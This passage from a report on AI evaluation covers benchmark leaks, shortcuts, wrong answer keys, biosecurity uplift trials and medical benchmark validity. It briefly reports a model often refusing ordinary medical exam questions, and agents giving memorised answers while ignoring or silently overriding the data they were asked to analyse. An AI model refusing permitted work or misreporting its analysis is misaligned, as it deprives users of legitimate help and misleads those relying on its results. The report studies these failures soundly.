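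SecureBio considers both marker strings and private held-out questions important. If a model does much better on public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. In the example above, the gap would be 12 points. With 200 public and 100 private questions, its margin of error would also be about 12 points, so evaluators would barely detect the leak and could easily miss a leak half that size.

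Evaluators can also check for leaks by rewording the questions or changing the numbers in them. A model that memorised the exact wording will then do worse, but one that learned the answer from a discussion of the question may still answer correctly. Rewording can also make a question harder by accident, and the lower score would look like evidence of a leak.

Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, but they can still closely resemble older questions, and they stay new only until developers train the next model. OpenAI's test with experimental results that scientists had not yet shared is a stronger version of this check, because the answers were also unavailable.

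*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites earlier reviews warning that contamination can make models seem better at handling new problems than they are, unless evaluators protect, update or redesign their tests. Updating a test makes scores from different years harder to compare.

Evaluators who can't rule out a leak can at least report which models might have benefited. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam, separately lists models released after the exam, because their developers had access to the questions.

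### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way to answer a question correctly without the knowledge or evidence that the test is supposed to require. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, the recall test, compared with 25% for random guessing.

This shortcut changes how much knowledge a score implies. If a model scores 73% and guesses at random on the questions it can't answer from knowledge, it answered 64% of the questions from knowledge. If it instead picks the longest option on those questions, and this works as well there as on the whole test, it answered only 50% from knowledge.

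The shortcut was a particular problem for O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to know whether filtering a model's training data could prevent it from learning hazardous biology. A model with no knowledge of the subject could still score 46%, which would make successful filtering look like a failure. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test.

For one version, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and removed every question that all three answered correctly. This removed 405 of the original 1,273 questions and left 868. If the three models had been guessing independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. Some of the removed questions may have been good ones, since a model that knows biology can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four.

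In the other version, which has 1,076 questions, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for length, without showing it the options together. Models trained on filtered data scored at about chance on this version.

In one of the stress tests, O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal processing to bring out hidden knowledge. Scores rose on the multiple-choice version but not on the other. The researchers suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. With only the multiple-choice results, they might have concluded that the models still had the hazardous knowledge.

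Some questions include an image but can be answered from the text alone. Evaluators can check for this by removing the images and running the test again. If a model scores 60% with the images and 50% without them, most of its score is not evidence that it can interpret images. This check matters for the Virology Capabilities Test, where most questions include an image, and for medical models that read scans.

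SecureBio is concerned that models may get better at picking up patterns in tests without becoming more useful in a laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra scored similarly on the original virology test and the "more shortcut-resistant" VCT-v2, but this is reassuring only if the new version isn't easier in some other way.

### Answers that don't come from the data

An AI agent may answer a question about data from prior knowledge instead of analysing the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested how often this happens by changing the data and checking whether the agents' answers changed too. They used 18 questions from BAISBench, a benchmark in which agents analyse measurements of gene activity in individual cells.

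Zhang and Li made three edited versions of the data for each question. In one, they shuffled and renamed entries without affecting the answer. In another, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in the third, they reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. They checked every edit using a statistic, chosen in advance for each question, that showed which answer the data supported.

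Agents running on three Claude models got 95% of the questions right with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li checked 16,091 tool calls by these agents and others running on OpenAI models, and found no sign that any agent had looked up the answers. For one run, they deleted the gene the agent was supposed to identify. The agent noticed the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks.

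After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit. The agents reported that the data couldn't settle the question in only 35% of runs, and in most of those they gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, they followed it 61% of the time. They averaged 41% on Zhang and Li's stricter score, which counts a correct answer only if the agent responds to both the removal and the reversal of the evidence.

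A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, so ignoring reversed evidence isn't always a mistake. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often (67%).

In a further experiment, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. This suggests that they could analyse the data but often relied on prior knowledge instead when they recognised the genes.

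The most accurate agents were not the ones that relied most on the data. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly but scored 31% on the stricter measure, while the weaker Haiku 4.5 answered 87% correctly and scored 56% on the stricter measure. With so few agents and questions, this reversal could be due to chance.

The scoring also rewarded the wrong behaviour. Because the benchmark kept its original answer key, nearly nine times in ten an agent that followed the reversed evidence scored lower than one that ignored it. AI judges that read a summary of the agent's work did no better. When agents could answer that the data were insufficient, the credit they got after the evidence was removed fell by more than half, and their accuracy on the original data did not drop. This option didn't solve the problem with reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer.

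Whether memorisation matters depends on the claim. A model can help someone with well-known biology whether it remembers the answer or works it out, so a developer worried about misuse should still take the 95% seriously. A company that says its agent can make discoveries from new data needs the stricter measure, because the agent can't rely on memory for a result that nobody has found yet.

### Wrong answer keys

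Zhang and Li started with 22 suitable questions from BAISBench but dropped four because the benchmark's own data didn't support the official answers. Humanity's Last Exam has prompted a much larger dispute about wrong answers.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and its own AI agent for searching the scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

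The way the exam's makers selected questions helps explain the errors. They accepted a question for human review only if leading models failed to answer it, and offered prizes of up to $5,000 for the best questions. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. A filter that removes the questions models answer correctly keeps the other 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers then have to find them, but according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers didn't have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

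Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, responded to the audit with a new expert review. They found a disagreement rate of about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert counted as disagreement. The rate for the whole exam was 15.4%. They had also run a bug bounty, which rewarded people for finding errors, and they planned a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

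The true error rate is uncertain. Exam questions could be based on unpublished research, so an answer that contradicts the literature may still be right. Experts can also wrongly reject or accept an answer. But even by the makers' lower figure, experts dispute nearly one in five answers in the subjects that matter most for biosecurity.

Wrong answer keys limit how high an accurate model can score. If a share w of the keys is wrong and a model never matches a wrong key by accident, a model with true accuracy p scores (1 − w)p, so a perfect model scores 1 − w. The table treats each estimate as the share of wrong keys.

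| Estimate for Humanity's Last Exam | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (makers' review) | 82% | 66% |
| 25% (one dissenting expert is enough) | 75% | 60% |
| 29% (FutureHouse's audit) | 71% | 57% |

If a misuse test had a threshold of 60%, the same model would cross it with 18% of the answer keys wrong but not with 29%. Wrong keys also shrink the measured gap between the model and experts, so comparing the two doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer adds filters when a model beats experts by at least ten points. If the model's true accuracy is 82% and the experts' is 70%, the true gap is 12 points. With 18% of the keys wrong, the measured gap is only 9.8 points, and the developer leaves the filters out.

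On a misuse test, wrong answer keys are more dangerous than leaked answers, because they can hide an ability that matters. The reverse is true on a medical test, where leaks can make a model look more able than it is. Wrong keys lower scores and leaks raise them, so the two can cancel out and a flawed test can still produce a plausible score. A score above the ceiling, which is the most that correct answers could earn, is a warning sign because the model must be giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. It may have memorised them or be reproducing the question writers' misconceptions.

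The most thorough revision so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. They reviewed all 2,500 public questions, approving 668 unchanged and 1,143 after repairs, and marking 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so these figures don't show that nearly three-quarters of the exam was wrong.

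The repairs raised models' scores on the text-only questions by about 7 to 10 points on average. GPT-5.2's score, for example, rose from 33% to 43%. Its score rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed. Gains on these questions were largest in physics and in biology and medicine, and smaller in chemistry.

Some of the improvement may be circular. Two teams of experts proposed repairs independently and a third group made the final decision, but all of them worked alongside leading models that generated and checked answers. If the experts tended to defer to the models, the new keys would favour the answers models already gave. Alibaba also develops some of the models in the comparison. FutureHouse's audit has a similar weakness because it relied partly on an AI agent.

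The revision also suggests an easy way to find errors in answer keys. Before the repairs, models were often very confident in answers that the key marked as wrong. Afterwards, their confidence matched their accuracy much better. Evaluators could therefore start by checking questions where several strong models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the key. Human experts should make the final decision, because models that learned from the same papers can share the same mistakes.

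### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

FutureHouse and Alibaba could find these errors because the questions were public. But publishing a test also lets its answers leak into training data, and publishing a realistic test of biological misuse could spread hazardous knowledge. SecureBio says the tests closest to a real threat may have to stay fully private.

When evaluators keep a test private, outsiders can't check the answer key, look for shortcuts or judge whether the questions measure what the evaluators say they do. If a private misuse test had as many wrong answers in its key as FutureHouse found in Humanity's Last Exam, a dangerous model could score far below its true ability, and outsiders couldn't see why. Secrecy also doesn't fully prevent leaks. Unless evaluators can run a model on their own computers, they have to send the questions to the developer and trust it not to keep them.

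Humanity's Last Exam has public questions, which anyone can check, and a private set for detecting models that have adapted to the public ones. It can publish questions because it excludes any about weapons of mass destruction. WMDP also publishes its questions, but only people who register can get the accompanying collection of biology papers.

For tests that must stay private, SecureBio recommends publishing a detailed account of the methods and sharing the questions confidentially with outside auditors, who can then reproduce the results. It admits that this only partly solves the problem. Readers of the public account can learn how experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but they can't check whether any particular answer is right.

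An auditor with confidential access could usefully estimate a private test's error rate without checking every question. Suppose she takes a random sample of 100 questions from a test of 322 and finds that 15 have the wrong answer marked as correct. The error rate for the whole test is then probably between 9% and 21%, so a model that answered every question correctly would probably score between 79% and 91%. She could also test models on the answer options alone, or with the images removed, and publish all of these results without revealing any questions.

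## Checking biology scores against what people achieve with AI

Even a biology test with a sound answer key and no leaked questions measures only what a model writes. Researchers have to watch people use a model to learn what they can do with its help, which is why SecureBio ranks uplift studies above benchmarks as evidence. The main studies so far are one large laboratory trial, a ten-person pilot, and several experiments in which people answered questions or wrote plans without doing laboratory work. People with AI did much better than people without it on the written tasks, but the gain in the laboratory was small and uncertain.

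### How an uplift study works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI model would help beginners fix the failed DNA reaction from the invented benchmark. They recruit students with no laboratory experience and split them at random into two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, and the control group can use only the internet. Both have the same equipment and two weeks to work. Someone then checks every tube for the right product without knowing which group each student was in.

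Random assignment makes it unlikely that the most motivated students all end up in one group. The control group shows how many beginners would have succeeded without AI. If 60% succeed with AI and 55% without it, the model accounts for about five percentage points, even if the successful students give it more credit.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the label "human uplift study", partly because "uplift" presupposes that AI helps. It recommends that researchers instead name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison.

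The size of the study also matters. Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, depends heavily on how many people succeed. If AI doubles the success rate from 30% to 60%, researchers need just over 30 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it doubles the rate from 3% to 6%, they need nearly 600 per group.

### The Active Site trial

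*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups, with 77 given AI and the internet and 76 given the internet alone. The study ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

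The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The control group could search the web and watch videos, but firewalls blocked AI tools. Neither group could ask other people for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

The five tasks used low-risk materials to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure, work out which equipment to use and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

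The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded at all three. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

Active Site's own summary gives the success rates for single tasks.

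| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference met that standard, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the comparison group (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

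Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. In a statistical model that allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

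After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gives a modest benefit, but the interval also includes a modest reduction in success.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the control group's.

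The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given a trial of that size a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would have needed about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

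The trial is evidence against a very large effect. The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better, so a gain that large looks unlikely for these people, tasks and models. In an essay for METR, one of the researchers who ran the trial writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

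### Where the participants went wrong

Assembling DNA was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the control group. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a closer analysis of the 77 people with AI.

According to the original records, 60 participants requested materials and 56 of those requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had also requested other components, so the requests alone don't show whether the 44 who failed knew what to use and lacked the skill to use it. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

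| Result for the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components with the wrong method | 4 |
| Made both choices correctly but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Based on the original records, the rate would have been 12 out of 56 (21%). Nearly half of the 65 failures involved a wrong choice of component or method, which someone could have corrected at a computer.

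The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the serious errors 2025 models made and handle badly written prompts much better. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

It is hard to say how much greater. If better advice had led all 31 people who chose wrongly to choose correctly, and they had then succeeded as often as the other 29, about 25 of the 77 would have assembled the DNA, or 32% instead of 16%. If all 31 had failed at the next stage, the rate would have stayed at 16%. The 32% figure is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on stage could be "as high as" 41%.

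A wrong component in a notebook also doesn't prove that a model recommended it. The participant may have left out information the model needed, or ignored good advice. These counts describe only the people with AI. The control group had to make the same choices without it and succeeded slightly more often, so the results show at most that AI was no better than searching the web for this task. Even with perfect advice on DNA, participants would have faced another obstacle, since more than four in five people with AI failed to produce the virus.

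Wrong advice also caused problems in an earlier, much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a protein, a three-day task. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three people with AI finished, compared with one without. With groups this small, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about 26% of the time if AI made no difference.

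The pilot's observations are more useful than its success rates. While preparing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced biologist would ignore this, but a beginner might spend an hour looking for the button. Switching to o1 reduced the problem.

### Novices at a computer

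The Active Site trial and *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. But the novices in the second study worked only at a computer, and AI made a large difference for them.

The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, is a ratio of odds. Their actual accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, by 41.3% to 31.0%, but lost to them on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, by 25.3% to 32.5%. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had what the paper calls ample time, so the difference in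 time may explain some of the novices' lead.

Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, did the programming and longer tasks. Switching allows a fair comparison of each person's results with and without AI, but a sample of ten is weak evidence about novices in general. Some participants also had experience of testing language models, which most beginners lack.

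The novices often did worse than the models they were using. A model alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices with AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. However, a few participants found some of that exam's questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early.

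AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, which may have left less for AI to add. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

When novices with AI said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake loses one point on a written test, but in a laboratory it can waste several days and the materials used.

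The form of the tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A benchmark question contains an expert's description of the problem, which a novice can paste into a chatbot. Most of the written tests also listed possible answers, which can make a question much easier. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) gives the example of naming the capital of Laos with and without four cities to choose from. The Active Site participants had to notice a problem and then describe it, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. A medical trial found the same gap between how models perform alone and what people achieve with them.

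### Trained biologists

Anthropic has run trials with people who have PhDs in biology but no background in weapons or defence. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave them 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult but published piece of virology. Graders checked 18 critical points, and failing any one would ruin the procedure.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
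|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone with tools | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The model working alone did about as well as the biologists using it.

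Differences between the models in the table are harder to interpret. The group with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the group with the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. If a schedule or a few unusually good biologists can shift the average by a point, the improvement with Mythos Preview is also uncertain. The groups only wrote procedures, and Anthropic warns that a large gap would remain between a perfect written procedure and carrying it out.

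For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tested whether AI could let a general biologist match a specialist. Six biologists, each working with someone skilled in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

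Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored marginally higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Both results are consistent with AI closing most of the gap between generalists and specialists. But no team worked without AI, so neither exercise measured how large the gap is without it. The time saved is the graders' estimate.

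Anthropic also ran a chemistry trial, in which seven chemists had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but results from three people give little idea of how well chemists do without AI.

Anthropic gives less weight to impressive results from short exercises like these, because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-specified tasks. It adds that getting the best science out of a model still takes expertise in both the science and the model. Larger trials would help settle how much weight the results deserve. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to expand its evaluations with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

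### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Some people took the Active Site result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down or teach. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Better chatbots will change little if novices fail mainly for lack of hands-on practice, but each new model could raise the success rate if the main cause is bad advice.

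Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to follow a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They regard expert judgement as a real barrier and basic laboratory skill as a weak one, and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on basic skill as a barrier.

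Part of the evidence is that many people have these skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. But most of those students had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, so they are a poor guide to what someone can learn alone. The Active Site control group, which had no teacher and no AI, is a better guide. More than half of the group learned to keep cells alive over several generations.

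The same trial also gives reasons to think that manual skill matters. Seventeen of the 29 people who had a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques performed. Practice might have removed some of these difficulties. If Jia and colleagues are right that reliable work takes weeks to months to learn, an eight-week trial can't easily distinguish a lasting barrier from a temporary one.

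Both explanations therefore seem partly right, though how much each one explains varies by task. The reanalysis makes the Active Site result less reassuring about later models, because bad advice is the problem developers are fixing fastest.

### Beginners or people with training

People also disagree about whom to test. One argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Another is that Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The Active Site participants were close to that description.

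People with training may be able to make better use of a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that how much AI helps users may depend on what they already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

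Experts who tested Mythos Preview felt that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. A novice's enthusiasm for AI is therefore poor evidence of uplift. In the Active Site trial, the AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

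An invented example shows why the choice of group matters. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of finishing a project from 1% to 2%, and a trained biologist's from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance grows more in relative terms, doubling rather than rising by half, but the biologist gains ten percentage points to the novice's one. If ten times as many novices as biologists try, AI adds the same number of successes in each group. A developer therefore also needs an estimate of how many novices and how many biologists might attempt something harmful, which no uplift study provides.

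None of these studies tested how trained biologists work in a laboratory when given AI. The essay for METR explains that such trials are harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and work with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight. It argues that researchers should start piloting them now. Active Site suggests that its method could also be extended to PhD students and to skills such as chemical synthesis.

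### How quickly a trial goes out of date

During the Active Site trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants got access to both before it ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, companies had released several newer models. A critic could fairly say that the trial tested models that few people still use.

Some of the trial's measurements will stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how well novices would do with only the internet. The control group now provides an estimate that researchers can compare with later results from people using AI. The record of where people got stuck also remains useful, as the reanalysis showed more than a year later. Even these findings will become outdated as people get better at using AI, or as companies build tools that guide users through an experiment.

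METR's essay proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks to assess models released in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is more than the VCT (about $0.4 million) but less than LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Finding staff is harder than finding the money. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, though repeating it should be quicker.

The proposal depends on the developer being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial gives worrying results. A developer can do that with a model it runs on its own computers, but not with one whose weights (the files that make up the model) anyone can download and keep. The developer therefore needs the evidence before it releases a downloadable model.

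It is also unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate what an attacker could achieve with AI. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and models with their filters off, which an attacker might not have. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a strongly motivated attacker might persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### What it would take for a benchmark to track uplift

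Benchmarks can fill in for trials in the months between them only if their scores predict what people achieve with AI. SecureBio calls such scores "correlates of uplift", and the Los Alamos researchers similarly suggested running a few large trials and using the results to design tests that are cheap to repeat. The idea is sound, but there is hardly any data yet to support it.

Checking benchmark scores against uplift first requires uplift estimates for several models. Active Site's participants could switch between models, so the trial produced only one estimate for a mixture of them, which is not enough to fit a trend. At two trials a year, collecting five estimates would take two years. With five estimates, the correlation between benchmark scores and uplift would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

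Newer models tend to score higher on almost everything, so if uplift also rises over time, a mathematics test might appear to predict uplift as well as a virology test does. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving different models to different groups within the same trial. METR's essay says that adding a model is straightforward once a trial has its participants, but each group would still have to be large enough to produce a useful estimate.

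Results for individual steps would provide more data than final success rates. For each of the 22 steps in the Active Site trial, researchers could write a benchmark question about the decision a participant had to make, test mid-2025 models on it, and check whether people got stuck where the models answered wrongly. They could start with choosing the components for the DNA task, because it takes no manual skill and has a clear right answer.

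The 2025 models did much worse on poor prompts, so a benchmark written in experts' language would have overstated their usefulness to beginners. Researchers could instead use prompts that participants wrote, with their permission and with hazardous material removed. Replaying a prompt is still an imperfect test, because a better first answer would have changed what the participant asked next.

A benchmark that predicts uplift now may also stop doing so. Once models always recommend the right components, questions about components will no longer distinguish between them, and further progress will depend on whatever limits people next, perhaps their technique. Evaluators would then need new questions and another trial to show which ones predict uplift.

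The best check would be for researchers to publish a prediction before the next trial. They might predict from the reanalysis that better advice will raise the AI group's success rate at assembling DNA from 16% to as much as 32%. Even if the rate did reach 32% and the control group's stayed at 18%, a trial the size of Active Site's would detect the difference less than two-thirds of the time.

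## Testing medical AI: from exam scores to patients

Biosecurity researchers have to test models on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, but medical researchers can test a model on the task its maker wants to sell it for, with real patients if necessary. They can therefore check whether a benchmark score predicts anything outside the test.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that tells people how urgently they need medical care. The table lists five kinds of evidence the company could offer, from easiest to hardest to collect.

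| Evidence | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model knows the medicine in the exam | Whether it can apply that knowledge to a real case |
| Graded conversations | Doctors would approve of its replies | Whether users understand the replies and act on them |
| Patient records and everyday tasks | It copes with the material that clinicians work with | Whether clinicians do better with it |
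| Trials with users | People make better decisions with it than without it | Whether their health improves |
| Trials with patients | Care improves in the place that ran the trial | Other places and later versions of the model |

### Licensing exams

MedQA, the exam-style questions that Claude Fable 5 often refused, was for years the usual test of medical models. Each question describes a patient in a short paragraph and lists possible answers. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% of the studies used public benchmarks made from medical exams, most commonly MedQA. Leading models now answer about 96% of MedQA questions correctly, so their scores do little to show which is better.

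Passing a licensing exam also means less for a model than for a person. Medical students who pass have spent years seeing patients under supervision, and researchers have studied how exam results relate to doctors' later careers. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam works the same way for a language model, so they tested that assumption using hospital records.

Researchers matched each MedQA question to ten patients at a large academic medical centre whose doctors had named the same drug or diagnosis in their notes. MedQA predicted clinical performance poorly. Models that answered a question correctly were often wrong about the matching patients, as the results for four of the seven models show.

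| Model | Score on MedQA | Score on patient cases | Score on patient cases when it got the matching question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |

GPT-4's chance of being right about a matching patient was one percentage point higher when it had answered the exam question correctly. Alaa and colleagues' figures for seven models give a correlation of about −0.06 between exam and patient scores, which is essentially none, although they call the relationship modest. Seven models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

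There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4's 28% partly reflects missing answers, because it often gave no answer to the real notes. One patient can also be much harder to diagnose than another with the same condition, and the doctor's recorded decision may have been wrong. Still, the study suggests some plausible causes of the gap. MedQA is multiple-choice, and models did worse when given more options. Its descriptions leave out the irrelevant details that fill real notes, and too many of its questions are about diagnosis rather than treatment.

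Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only how well each benchmark matched them, so that no patient data would leave the hospital. This resembles SecureBio's search for benchmark results that track uplift, but such checks are much more practical in medicine because hospitals already keep records of how they treated patients.

### Answering without the image

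Many medical benchmarks include scans or photographs. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested whether six models needed these images to answer the questions. On picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% without the images. On similar questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%.

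A high score without the image can reflect sound reasoning from the text. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the patient's account alone provides the basis for 75% to 80% of diagnoses, so a good doctor would also get many of these questions right without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing.

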